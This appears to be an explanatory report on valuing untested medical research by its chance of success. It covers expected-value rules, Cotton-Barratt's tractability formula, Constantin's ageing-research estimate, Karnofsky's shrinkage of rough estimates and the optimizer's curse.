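# Weighing medical research by its chance of success: how to value treatments that have not been tested or built

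## What it means to discount a cause by its chance of success

Health funders such as charities, foundations and governments can buy treatments that already work or pay for research into treatments that have not yet been built or tested. Cost-effectiveness analysis, the usual way of comparing health programmes, divides the health a programme produces by its cost. For a proven treatment, analysts can take both figures largely from experience. Research may lead to nothing, so funders must also decide how far to reduce its estimated value to reflect its chance of success. This report calls that reduction a discount. Economists also use the word for giving less weight to later benefits, which is a separate adjustment.

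Two real commitments show the choice. In August 2026 the American funder Coefficient Giving (2026) announced the largest grant in its history, $276 million shared with the charity evaluator GiveWell, for insecticide-treated bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* estimates that the grant will avert about 67,000 deaths, which works out to roughly $4,100 per death averted. The evidence behind the estimate is good. GiveWell drew on a systematic review of net trials in several countries and compared child deaths in Congolese households on either side of provincial borders where only one side had recently received nets.

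The other commitment dates from 2023, when Wellcome's *Funding for late-stage development of a tuberculosis vaccine candidate* announced that the British foundation and the Gates Foundation would pay about $550 million for one trial of the vaccine candidate M72/AS01E (M72). In a smaller trial, M72 had given infected adults about 50% protection against lung tuberculosis over three years. A vaccine that effective could save 8.5 million lives over 25 years, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Gates MRI, the non-profit institute running the new trial. Results should come in late 2028, and if they are bad, the trial will have produced some knowledge but no vaccine.

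### The simple rule

The usual way to put both options on one scale is to multiply the benefit by the chance of getting it:

*expected benefit per dollar = (benefit if the research succeeds × chance that it succeeds) ÷ cost*

The part in brackets is an expected value, which is the sum of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. This version has only two outcomes, success and failure, and failure adds nothing to the sum.

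In an invented example, a proven treatment averts 2,000 deaths for $10 million, or one death for every $5,000. A research project also costs $10 million and has a 10% chance of producing a treatment that would avert 50,000 deaths. Its expected benefit is 5,000 deaths averted, at $2,000 each, so by this rule the research is two and a half times as cost-effective. The two options would be equally cost-effective if the chance of success were 4%, because 4% of 50,000 is 2,000, so a funder who can't tell whether the chance is 2% or 20% doesn't know which option is better.

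Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, endorsed the principle with a similar example. It would value a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths the same as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. On this view, a funder has no reason to prefer safety or risk for its own sake.

To keep the arithmetic short, the invented example leaves out the cost of making and delivering the new treatment. In real cases that omission matters a lot. Dividing M72's 8.5 million lives by the $550 million cost of the trial would give an impressive but meaningless figure, because it would exclude the cost of some two decades of earlier development and of vaccinating a large part of the world.

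### Measuring the benefit

Counting deaths averted is a crude way to compare the two programmes. Bed nets mostly prevent deaths among children under five, while M72 is for adolescents and adults, so the years of life saved per death averted differ between them. The counts also leave out illness that people survive.

Health economists therefore use units that combine length and quality of life, such as the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). WHO's *The Global Health Observatory* defines one DALY as the loss of the equivalent of one year of full health. A disease's DALYs are the years of life people lose by dying early plus the years of healthy life they lose to disability, and a good programme averts these losses.

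The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, measures how much health a treatment adds. NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to pay for, counts a year of life in perfect health as one QALY and weights each year lived by its quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. York Health Economics Consortium's *Quality-Adjusted Life Year (QALY)* (2016) describes someone who lives ten years at a weight of 0.8 and then five at 0.5, for a total of 10.5 QALYs. A treatment that kept the last five years at 0.8 would raise the total to 12, a gain of 1.5.

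### Where the chance comes from

A new drug starts as preclinical research, which covers the biology of a disease and the first tests of a possible treatment before any human trial. In the United States, the developer then asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test the drug in people, runs a series of trials, and applies for approval to sell it. The path from the first human trial to approval takes about seven years on average, according to *How Changes to Funding for the NIH … Would Affect the Development of New Drugs* (Congressional Budget Office, 2025). *Step 3*, part of the FDA's public guidance on clinical research, describes the trials roughly as follows.

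| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Safety and dose | About 70% |
| II | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | First evidence of effect, side effects | About 33% |
| III | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the product benefits a specific population | About 25–30% |

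Vaccine trials can be far larger because researchers have to wait for a small fraction of participants to fall ill. M72's Phase III trial enrolled 20,000 people at 54 sites in five countries.

The last column of the table gives base rates, or how often similar candidates succeeded in the past. Multiplying the three shares suggests that 6 or 7 of every 100 candidates entering Phase I get through Phase III. The FDA doesn't say which years or diseases these shares cover, so they are only a rough guide to any particular candidate. M72 has already passed Phase II, so only Phase III remains, and it is debatable whether to compare M72 with all drugs, all vaccines or only tuberculosis vaccines. The last group is small, and Hoffman (2026) reported in August that one vaccine in it, VPM1002, had missed its goal in a Phase III trial of 6,950 infants.

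A prior is the probability distribution that someone holds before seeing a particular estimate. It often comes from a base rate, and choosing which base rate to use takes judgement. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) gives the example of a charity that treats children for worms. The prior for its value per dollar might be based on the average for deworming charities, health charities or all charities, and nobody has any of those averages.

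### What the rule leaves out

Even with good inputs, the simple rule is incomplete in four ways, and each of them can reverse a ranking.

**A vaccine can succeed to different degrees.** According to the Daily Guardian's *Study makes strong health and economic argument for investing in new TB*, the World Health Organization estimated that a tuberculosis vaccine for adolescents and adults would avert 4.6 to 8.5 million deaths between 2025 and 2050 if it were 50% effective, and 6.7 to 12.3 million if it were 75% effective. The 8.5 million lives that M72's backers quote is the top of the range for a 50% effective vaccine, and the estimate starts four years before they expect to apply for approval. Gavi's *New “blockbuster” tuberculosis vaccines could save seven million lives by 2050* gives a newer estimate of 7.3 million, assuming new vaccines arrive from 2029.

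When outcomes vary this much, a project's chance of success is undefined until someone specifies what counts as success. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project has a 15% chance of producing a weak treatment that averts 10,000 deaths, a 6% chance of a good one that averts 50,000 and a 4% chance of an excellent one that averts 80,000. Its chance of success is 25% if the funder counts any of these treatments as a success, 10% if the treatment must be at least good, and 4% if it must be excellent. The expected benefit is 7,700 deaths averted under all three definitions.

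The solution is to add up all the outcomes or, if that isn't possible, to set a threshold beforehand. The WHO does something like this with its "preferred product characteristics" for tuberculosis vaccines, which appear in an investment case on the Stop TB Partnership's site. But even a clear threshold may not settle whether a treatment succeeded. VPM1002 had to be no worse than the existing vaccine, BCG, at preventing infection in newborns, and the investigators still find the result hard to interpret, partly because infection is only a proxy for disease.

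**The chance depends on the budget and the date.** The chance that the world has any effective tuberculosis vaccine for adults by 2050 is surely higher than M72's chance of passing its trial by 2028, since M72 was one of 17 candidates in development when Wellcome announced the money. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, therefore ties the chance of success to total spending. His illustrative guess for nuclear fusion is a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much on it as it has so far.

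Dates matter because research pays off slowly. The Congressional Budget Office estimated what would happen if the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the US, permanently cut its funding for outside preclinical researchers by 10%. It projected 1 fewer new drug in the first decade, 9 fewer in the second and 20 fewer in the third. An evaluation after ten years would therefore miss most of the effect.

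**Research often brings a discovery forward.** To credit a grant with a result, a funder has to compare what happens with the grant to what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). This applies to proven treatments too. GiveWell expects its grant to distribute about 92 million nets, and it thinks other funders would have paid for half of them. With research, Cotton-Barratt points out, work that isn't done now is usually done later by someone else.

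If the new treatment in the invented example averts its 50,000 deaths evenly over 25 years, it averts 2,000 a year. If another team would have found it three years later anyway, the grant adds only three years of benefit, or 6,000 deaths averted. With a 10 per cent chance of success, the expected number is 600. The cost per expected death averted rises from $2,000 to about $16,700, far more than for the proven treatment.

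How long the wait would have been is very hard to establish, even in hindsight. The economist Pierre Azoulay and three co-authors looked at 557 drugs that the FDA approved between 2000 and 2023 and asked which of them drew on NIH projects that a 40% smaller budget would have cut. Just over half of the drugs, 51.4%, had a patent citing at least one study from those projects, according to MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*. For 11.7% of the drugs, such studies made up at least a quarter of the citations. Only 14 drugs had a patent citing one of those projects that had directly produced findings for that drug. A citation also doesn't show that the drug would never have existed otherwise, as the economists say. The delay is probably longest where companies see little profit, and Gates MRI exists to work on such products, which counts in M72's favour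 but isn't reflected in its probability of success.

**The next dollar may buy less than the average dollar.** The average return on research is the benefit per dollar of everything spent so far. A new funder needs the marginal return, which is the benefit of the next dollar. Suppose that $10 million buys the invented project a 10% chance of success and $50 million buys 25%. Over the whole $50 million, the expected benefit is 12,500 deaths averted at $4,000 each, less than the proven treatment's $5,000. But the last $40 million adds only 7,500 of those deaths averted, at about $5,300 each. A funder arriving after the first $10 million would therefore expect to avert more deaths per dollar by buying the proven treatment.

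Returns on additional spending also fall for proven treatments. GiveWell could make its grant so large only by including provinces where nets come closer to the minimum value for money it accepts. For research, it is harder to tell how quickly returns fall. The 10% cut modeled by the Congressional Budget Office would eventually lead to about 4.5% fewer new drugs. This looks like a falling return, but companies also fund much preclinical work, so the drop would be less than 10% even if returns were constant. The office says an important uncertainty is whether the projects that lost funding would have been better or worse than average.

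### Four views of the discount

People who accept all of this still disagree about how to set the chance and how much to trust the answer. Four views have developed:

- Cotton-Barratt holds that ignorance of a problem's difficulty rarely moves the estimate by more than a factor of ten or so, provided that a solution is plausible at all.
- GiveWell argued in 2011 that a funder should pull a bold estimate back towards past experience, and pull harder the rougher the estimate is.
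- Drug developers, and the analysts who value their candidates, build up the chance stage by stage from the record of similar candidates.
- Open Philanthropy argued that a funder can rightly back work that is more than 90% likely to fail, because a few enormous successes can pay for all the rest.

These are not sealed camps. Holden Karnofsky wrote both the GiveWell essay and, five years later, Open Philanthropy's case for betting on rare successes.

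Much of the disagreement is about facts. Cotton-Barratt's optimism is better supported if heavy spending on hard but soluble problems tends to succeed, and fifty years of cancer research are the longest test available. Betting on rare successes looks better if some people can tell in advance which treatments will work. Otherwise, a funder should expect little more than the base rate. Research on slowing ageing is harder to assess because its most ambitious treatments do not exist and so have no track record. How much to discount them depends on how far anyone can forecast their success.

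## The view that unknown difficulty changes the answer less than it seems

In a series of essays from 2014 and 2015, Cotton-Barratt argues that a funder can estimate a cure's chance of success without knowing whether it needs another $10 million of research or another $10 billion. The method is to treat the uncertainty about difficulty as a probability distribution, which leads to a short formula. Even a large mistake about difficulty changes the formula's result fairly little.

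Cotton-Barratt had one-off problems in mind, such as building an economical fusion reactor. People have to solve such a problem only once, and they can't easily compare it with past tasks. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but planners could estimate its cost fairly well.

### The box model

In the model, each problem has a difficulty, D, which is the total money, labour and other resources needed to solve it. Nobody knows D beforehand, and spending produces nothing until the total reaches D, when the problem is completely solved.

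The model is for cases where nobody knows even the order of magnitude of D. As a rough test, the funder should think no tenfold range, from X to 10X, is more than 30% likely to contain D. Someone that uncertain should have a wide, smooth spread of beliefs on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the amount by ten. Cotton-Barratt replaces that spread with a log-uniform distribution, which is flat on this scale from the lowest plausible difficulty, x, to the highest, y. He says the flat version is never exactly right, though in the example he draws it is never wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range.

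Suppose a funder thinks a vaccine could take anything from $1 million to $10 billion. That range covers four tenfold steps, so each step gets a 25% chance. Now suppose researchers have spent $100 million and still have no vaccine. They have used up the first two steps, and if the funder remains sure that a vaccine is possible, the other two now get 50% each. The general rule is:

*chance that the next dollar brings success = 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/z))*

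Here z is total spending so far and ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln 100 is about 4.6, another $1 million now buys a 0.22% chance of success. If spending reached $1 billion without a vaccine, another $1 million would buy only about a 0.04% chance.

A solution may never come, so Cotton-Barratt adds p, the probability that people solve the problem by the time total spending reaches y. The chance from the next dollar becomes k/z, where k measures tractability:

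*k = p ÷ ln(y/z)*

With p in the formula, y can be any total above past spending for which the funder is willing to guess p, not just the top of the range. Each tenfold increase in spending adds the same probability of success, so a 50% chance by 100 times past spending is equivalent to a 25% chance by ten times. Both give a k of about 0.11.

The even spread is only an assumption, and Cotton-Barratt compares it with a Pareto distribution, which someone who knew nothing about the scale of a problem would use. The chance of success from the next dollar is then α/z, where the constant α controls how much probability goes to extreme difficulty. Past spending, z, has the same effect in both formulas. Cotton-Barratt leans towards the even spread because people may find it easier to guess an upper limit than a value for α.

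### From a chance to a benefit per dollar

Research mostly brings discoveries forward, so the benefit of an extra dollar is getting the solution sooner. Cotton-Barratt starts with a sole funder who can spend a dollar this year or keep it until next year. Spending it now buys a k/z chance of having the solution a year earlier. If the solution is worth B a year, the expected gain is kB/z, which the funder can compare with the interest from keeping the dollar. If interest is 3% and there is at least an even chance of success before total spending reaches 1,000 times its current level, the funder should keep spending until the total reaches about twice the annual benefit.

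Most problems have many funders, whose budgets tend to grow. The derivation then takes four steps.

1. The world now spends R(0) a year on the problem, and this amount grows at a steady rate, f. Total past spending, z, comes to about R(0)/f. With growth of 4% a year, z is about 25 times R(0).
2. Steady growth also raises total spending by the same percentage every year, and under the box model equal percentage increases carry equal chances of success. If the total takes N years to reach y, the chance in each of those years is p/N. For small f, N is about ln(y/z)/f.
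3. Suppose the solution would have come in year n, when the world spends R(n). An extra dollar today lets researchers finish 1/R(n) of a year sooner, which is worth B/R(n).
4. The expected benefit is the sum of these gains over all the years, each multiplied by p/N. Since R(n) grows at rate f, the gains shrink at that rate, and over a long period they add up to about B/(f × R(0)). Multiplying by p/N cancels f.

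What remains is the formula that Cotton-Barratt recommends for a first estimate:

*benefit per dollar = pB ÷ (R(0) × ln(y/z))*

Total past spending, z, now appears only in the ratio y/z. The main divisor is annual spending, and dividing by z instead would make the answer 25 times too small at 4% growth.

The derivation also assumes that other funders don't react to the extra dollar, and that B grows with the economy fast enough to offset the usual discounting of later benefits. It leaves out the money other funders save when the problem is solved early, but Cotton-Barratt thinks this omission will rarely change the answer by more than a factor of two.

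The three parts of the formula correspond to qualities that charity evaluators already assessed informally. B is a cause's scale, 1/R(0) is its neglectedness and p/ln(y/z) is its tractability. Before this formula, it was unclear how to quantify tractability.

### The fusion example

Cotton-Barratt's *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* (2014) applies the formula to nuclear fusion. A quick search suggested that the world spent $1.5 billion a year on fusion research, which he raised to $5 billion to allow for inputs other than money. He guessed that working fusion would be worth $1,000 billion a year, a little over 1% of the world economy. With his even chance of success by 100 times past spending, the sum is:

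*(0.5 × $1,000 billion) ÷ ($5 billion × 4.6) = about $22 of benefit per dollar*

If an even chance of success required 10,000 times past spending instead of 100 times, the problem would be a hundred times harder, but the benefit would only halve, to about $11 per dollar. This is because the logarithm of 10,000 is twice that of 100. At a million times past spending, the benefit would still be about $7 per dollar.

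Errors in the other inputs can change the estimate more, because no logarithm reduces their effect. If the chance of success by 100 times past spending were 5% instead of 50%, the benefit would fall to about $2.2 per dollar. Using the original $1.5 billion for annual spending would instead raise it to about $72. So Cotton-Barratt's rough allowance for non-financial inputs matters more here than a hundredfold error about difficulty, and he describes his figure for B as guesswork.

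### Problems that may be impossible or out of reach

Unknown difficulty changes the answer less than it seems only for problems that people can probably solve. Cotton-Barratt told a reader of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* that if a problem may be impossible, the value of working on it is the chance that it is possible times the value the work would have if the problem were known to be possible. A perpetual motion machine has a tiny chance of being possible, so the value of working on one is also tiny.

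Failure so far should also lower the estimated chance that a problem is soluble. Suppose the funder in the vaccine example began with a 50% chance that any vaccine was possible. If one was possible, spending $100 million had a 50% chance of finding it. When that spending fails, the chance that a vaccine is possible falls from one in two to one in three. Cotton-Barratt thinks funders hardly need to do this calculation, since they can use their best current estimate. That is reasonable as long as they lower the estimate after failures.

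Other problems can probably be solved, but not yet, such as sending people to other stars. The box model fits these badly because it assumes the next dollar has some chance of solving the problem. Cotton-Barratt handles them by multiplying k by an adjustment factor, θ. θ is 1 when the box model fits and close to zero when nobody could plausibly succeed at anything like current spending. His claim that tractability rarely changes an answer by more than about a factor of ten applies after adjusting for p and θ. He also advises against using the simple formula unless a solution within a decade or two is at least plausible.

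Thomas Kwa (2022) makes a similar argument in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*. Kwa's baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved by the next doubling of resources. If a problem were ten times less tractable, even a thousandfold increase in resources would give only about a 10% chance of solving it, and Kwa thinks most problems that people can solve in theory are easier than that. If a problem were ten times more tractable, the next doubling would more or less solve it, and such opportunities are rare. Most problems therefore fall within a factor of ten of the baseline. Kwa excludes problems that may be insoluble, that nobody has a plan for attacking, or for which the next doubling is unusually unhelpful.

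This offers limited reassurance, because a hundredfold range is the difference between $50 and $5,000 per DALY, and the exclusions cover much of what makes ambitious medical research risky. Treating p as a single number is also somewhat doubtful. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), a paper on humanity's long-term prospects, uses a different model, in which effort changes a true toss-up more than it changes an outcome that is nearly settled. An observer who can't tell which way the second outcome is settled might still give both a 50% chance.

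### Whole fields of research

Medical research consists of thousands of problems, and some are always being solved. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, argues that progress across such a field also tends to rise with the logarithm of spending, so each doubling of total resources brings roughly the same benefit as the last.

Suppose a field has thirty equally valuable problems: ten that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each. If researchers start with the easiest, the first ten solutions cost $10 million in total, the next ten cost $100 million and the last ten cost $1 billion, so each group of ten costs ten times as much as the one before.

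Researchers don't really know which problems are easiest, so Cotton-Barratt tried other orders of work. With perfect knowledge, they would start with the problems that offer the most benefit for their cost, and he expects this to give roughly logarithmic returns over a central range. With no knowledge, they might work on everything at once. He modelled this with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units of spending, the benefit of an extra unit fell by a factor of 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would give a factor of 2. With 200 problems spread over a wider range of difficulty, it fell by a factor of 1.9.

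The argument assumes that difficulties span several orders of magnitude and that benefits have little to do with difficulty. It also doesn't apply to fields in which one discovery is worth far more than the next best, which excludes a lot for anyone who thinks a few very large successes produce most of the value of research. Returns may also be higher than the law implies when a field is new and lower when it is nearly finished.

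Some historical evidence supports the logarithmic law. If resources grow exponentially and returns are logarithmic, discoveries should come at a steady rate. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who found this pattern in 1978 for first-rate scientific discoveries. New drug approvals in the United States have also accumulated at a roughly steady pace while spending has grown exponentially. Cotton-Barratt accepts that running out of easy discoveries may not fully explain the drug figures, so they are consistent with the law but not strong evidence for it.

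This approach is practical because a funder can use a field's actual rate of progress instead of guessing p or y. Giving What We Can's *How valuable is medical research?* (2014) describes Cotton-Barratt's attempt to do this for medicine as a whole. He counts about $600 billion of resources a year, made up of $270 billion in money and an allowance for talent and for progress in other areas. Each year of research adds perhaps 0.05 QALYs to the lifetime total of each person who benefits. Three billion people benefit and about one in 70 dies each year, so the gain is about 2 million QALYs a year. Extra research puts the field ahead of schedule, but the advantage shrinks by 3% a year as the field grows, so the total gain is 33 times the first year's.

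This comes to about 70 million QALYs for $600 billion, or $8,500 per QALY, with a rough 90% range of $2,000 to $36,000. The British health service was typically willing to pay up to about $50,000 per QALY for treatment. The estimate therefore suggests that rich countries spend too little on medical research, but also that an average dollar of research does less good than a dollar spent on bed nets. The least certain input is how much longer, healthier life is due to research, which Cotton-Barratt could narrow only to between 0.15 and 1.5 QALYs per person per decade.

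### How well medicine fits the model

An average for all of medicine doesn't help a funder much in choosing between diseases, so Dalton applied the model for single problems to diseases that mostly affect poor countries, assuming that research would eventually lead to near-eradication of each one. The median estimate for the whole group was 13.9 DALYs averted per $1,000, or $72 per DALY, with a rough 95% interval of 1.43 to 130 DALYs per $1,000.

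Dalton estimates that research on diarrhoeal disease averted 121 DALYs per $1,000, while research on leprosy averted 0.058. He attributes the gap largely to the burden of disease, which was 89 million DALYs a year for diarrhoeal disease and 5,500 for leprosy. This seems to support the view that scale matters more than difficulty, but the evidence is partly circular because Dalton did not consider the biology of particular diseases or the technical obstacles to treating them. His estimates therefore had little room to show large differences in difficulty.

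Giving What We Can, where Cotton-Barratt was director of research in 2014, raised this problem in its report *Medical Research* (2015). It called the analysis very abstract and pointed out that more money may not bring a discovery forward much at all, which it thought probably led to a significant overestimate for several of the diseases. Dalton acknowledged that existing treatments are another difficulty. If cheap drugs could effectively eradicate a disease ten years before a vaccine was ready, getting the vaccine two years sooner would be worth almost nothing, yet in the model it would avert two years of the disease's entire burden.

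The even spread of difficulty also fits some stages of medical research better than others. Cotton-Barratt warns that it can fail when a task combines an unknown part with a predictable one, because the total cost can't be less than the cost of the predictable part. Every new treatment has to go through human trials, and developers know roughly what those cost. For M72, the tuberculosis vaccine candidate now in Phase III, nearly all the remaining chance of success depends on completing one trial of about $550 million, and half a trial would be of little use. A commenter on Kwa's post makes the same point about COVID-19 vaccines. Raising total spending from $1 million to $2 million wouldn't have solved the problem, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have. The even spread fits earlier research better, when nobody yet knows which approach will work.

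Medical solutions also rarely arrive all at once. A partly effective vaccine like M72 may come first and a better one later. When a reader asked whether it was realistic to treat technical progress as either success or failure, Cotton-Barratt agreed that it isn't always. This simplification could make the model's estimate too low or too high, because partial treatments bring some of the benefit earlier than the model allows but leave less for the final solution to add.

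### An estimate for ageing research

The best-known use of the formula on a medical goal that nobody has reached concerns ageing. Sarah Constantin, who ran a non-profit that tests anti-ageing treatments, made the estimate in 2018 and republished it in *Cost-effectiveness of aging research* (SarahC, 2019). Constantin estimated that ageing research would cost $42 per DALY, less than bed nets.

Constantin estimated the benefit of a hypothetical treatment that delays age-related disease by ten years, starting at age 50. A 60-year-old, for example, would have the disease risk of today's 50-year-olds. For each age group, Constantin multiplied the number of people worldwide by the difference between their average disease burden and that of the group ten years younger. The total was 176.8 million DALYs a year, about a quarter of the burden of all age-related disease. It doesn't count any extra years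 of life, so it is conservative in that respect.

Constantin used two figures for annual spending: $1.8 billion to $4.5 billion for research on ageing itself, and about $104 billion for all research on age-related disease, including cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Constantin writes z in the formula where Cotton-Barratt writes R(0), but correctly uses annual figures.

The last input was tractability, p/ln(y/z). Constantin entered it as a single number, equally likely to fall anywhere from 0.1 to 1, with a mean of 0.56. The optimistic end drew on predictions by Aubrey de Grey, a prominent campaigner for research on reversing ageing, and the pessimistic end on a British panel on longevity. With this mean, spending $104 billion gives a cost of about $1,050 per DALY. The $42 figure corresponds to spending about $4.2 billion, near the top of the narrow range.

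A tractability of 0.56 is very high. It implies that success is certain by the time total spending reaches about six times what the world has spent so far, and has an even chance by about 2.4 times. If spending grew by 5% a year, the even chance would arrive in 18 years and certainty in 37. Tractability is a probability divided by a logarithm, and its plausible values are usually much smaller than Constantin's range of 0.1 to 1, which would be a natural way to express doubt about a probability. Cotton-Barratt's fusion guess gives 0.11, almost at the bottom of that range.

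Replacing only this input gives the following costs.

| Assumed tractability | p/ln(y/z) | Chance added by the next doubling of total spending | Cost per DALY, counting only ageing research | Cost per DALY, counting all research on age-related disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constantin's mean | 0.56 | 39% | $42 | $1,050 |
| Kwa's baseline | 0.14 | 10% | $160 | $4,100 |
| Even chance by 100 times past spending | 0.11 | 7.5% | $220 | $5,400 |
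| Even chance by 1,000 times past spending | 0.07 | 5% | $320 | $8,100 |
| Cotton-Barratt's guess for ageing | 0.035 | 2.4% | $670 | $16,800 |

The last row uses numbers that Cotton-Barratt offered in 2014 for stopping most of the ageing processes in cells. He guessed a 20% chance of success by the time spending reached 300 times the past total. His tractability is 16 times lower than Constantin's, partly because his goal was harder than a ten-year delay. He added that an earlier estimate of his, for a conference talk, had made ageing research look a couple of orders of magnitude better, but he didn't say which inputs had changed. Two people using the same formula can evidently disagree about tractability by more than the factor of ten or so that Cotton-Barratt expects, at least when the goal is a treatment that doesn't yet exist.

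The disagreement is large enough to affect the comparison with bed nets. Constantin put nets at $437.50 per DALY, although the figures given for them, $1,965 for about eight DALYs, work out at about $246. Ageing research is more cost-effective than nets on either figure if it costs $42 per DALY, but only on the $437.50 figure if it costs $320.

These costs also leave out delivery. Dalton could reasonably ignore the cost of distributing a vaccine that eradicates a disease, because someone would have to pay it sooner or later. A treatment for ageing would probably have to continue for life, so having it a year earlier means paying for an extra year of treatment. If it cost $100 a year, an invented price, for each of about a billion people over 60, delivery alone would cost roughly $570 per DALY.

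The estimate also depends on which research is counted. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (2025), a guide to mistakes in rough estimates of this kind, warns that measuring the benefit of a broad goal while counting only a narrow set of work towards it makes the goal look more neglected than it is. The $42 figure is open to this objection because it compares the benefit of delaying every major disease of old age with the small budget of one specialty. One reader told Constantin that progress against ageing would depend on large fields such as stem cell biology and genetic engineering. Constantin accepted the point but replied that specialists in ageing had made the most striking recent advance, the discovery of senolytics, drugs that clear away worn-out cells.

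Even the narrow budget is hard to estimate. Constantin thought the true figure was probably close to the NIH's ageing budget, but the NIH institute for ageing also pays for a lot of research on Alzheimer's disease. According to Fitt Insider's *The Economics of Longevity* (2026), only about half a per cent of the NIH budget goes to the biology of ageing.

Counting all $104 billion overstates the cost per DALY, because much of that money goes to cancer drugs and other treatments whose benefits are not included in the 176.8 million DALYs. Constantin's model can count part of the wider research instead. If a tenth of it counts, the cost is about $150 per DALY with Constantin's figure for tractability, and about $1,100 with an even chance of success by the time spending reaches 1,000 times the past total.

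## The view that bold estimates should be cut towards past experience

Constantin's figure of $42 per DALY for ageing research depends on a guess about tractability, and Cotton-Barratt's guess makes the cost 16 times higher. In a 2011 essay for GiveWell, Holden Karnofsky argues that a funder should move an estimate this rough a long way towards the amount of good that such programmes usually do.

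Karnofsky argued against taking an admittedly rough estimate at face value on the grounds that it is as likely to be too low as too high. People who do this might add that even a 75% chance of failure would leave a quarter of the value, which is still excellent. In his counterexample, someone can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but makes a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. If they took the guess literally, they would let the child drown. A funder who reasons this way also gives charities no reason to be open about their results, because the funder will prefer a vague plan with a high estimate to a well-documented one with a lower estimate.

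The philosopher Toby Ord replied that this objection applies to calculating expected values badly, not to maximising them. That seems right, so the dispute is about how large the correction should be.

### How the correction works

Karnofsky's simplest example is BeerAdvocate, a website that ranked beers as if each had ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66 out of 5. Under that rule, a beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

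Cost-effectiveness estimates don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky's version uses standard deviations, which measure how widely values spread around their average. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s. The new estimate is x, and its error is also normal, with standard deviation e. Then:

*adjusted estimate = m + w × (x − m), where w = s² ÷ (s² + e²)*

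The weight, w, is the fraction of the distance from the prior to the estimate that the funder should move. It is close to 1 for a precise estimate and close to 0 for a very rough one.

Health programmes can differ in value by factors of hundreds, so it makes sense to apply the formula to logarithms. Suppose a funder's benchmark is a proven treatment, and the prior for other programmes is centred on it with a standard deviation of 0.5 in powers of ten. About two-thirds of programmes then fall between a third of the benchmark's value and three times its value. An analyst estimates that a research programme is 100 times as good as the benchmark, which is 2 on this scale. If the error has a standard deviation of 1.0, meaning that the analyst could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, the steps are:

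1. The weight is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 1), or 0.2.
2. The adjusted estimate is 0.2 × 2, or 0.4.
3. Converting back from logarithms, 10 to the power 0.4 is about 2.5.

The programme is probably better than the benchmark, but by about 2.5 times rather than 100. If the error were 0.5, the weight would be one half and the estimate would be 10 times the benchmark.

| Standard deviation of the error, in powers of ten | Weight on the estimate | Median value after the cut | Mean value after the cut |
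|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 40 times the benchmark | 45 times |
| 0.5 | 50% | 10 times | 14 times |
| 1.0 | 20% | 2.5 times | 4.3 times |
| 2.0 | 6% | 1.3 times | 2.4 times |

The means are higher than the medians because a programme's value can turn out far higher than expected but can't fall below zero in this model. A funder who wants to maximise expected value should use the mean.

The formula also shows how much further evidence should change the estimate. Four independent estimates of 100 times, each with an error of 1.0, are equivalent to one with an error of 0.5, so they raise the median to 10, compared with 2.5 for a single estimate with an error of 1.0. Karnofsky accordingly gives more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support.

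He also used the formula on an ordinary scale, with a prior mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1. If someone claims a value of X and the error is as large as X, the adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1). A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 100 about 0.01, so beyond a certain point bolder claims are worth less. This depends on the error growing with the claim. If the error stays at 1.0 on the logarithmic scale, a claim of 10,000 times shrinks to 6.3 times, which is still more than 2.5 times.

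### Why the best-looking option disappoints

A funder who compares many programmes and picks the one with the highest estimate has another reason to cut that estimate towards past experience. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the chosen estimate is too high on average, even if each estimate on its own is as likely to be too low as too high. This is because picking the highest estimate tends to select a programme whose value was overestimated.

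If three options are all worth zero and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average 0.85, so a funder who believes it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With thirty options, the average disappointment is about 2. It is smaller when the options really differ in value. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) shows that if the true values of three options are 1 apart, the funder picks the best one 73% of the time but still overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 on average, rather than the 0.22 given in the original paper.

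The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the chosen option may still be the right one, and that the mistake is to believe its estimate. This is true when all the estimates are equally rough, but if some are rougher than others, the funder may also choose badly. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 15 well-studied programmes and 15 speculative ones. Both groups had the same spread of true values, but the speculative group's errors were four times as large. A speculative programme had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and choosing it was usually a mistake. Ignoring the speculative group saved nearly twice as many lives as picking the highest estimate overall.

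Smith and Winkler's remedy is the same kind of weighted average that Karnofsky proposed in 2011. In titotal's simulation, this meant multiplying the estimates for well-studied programmes by 0.8 and those for speculative ones by 0.2. The funder then chose correctly between the best programme in each group about 75% of the time.

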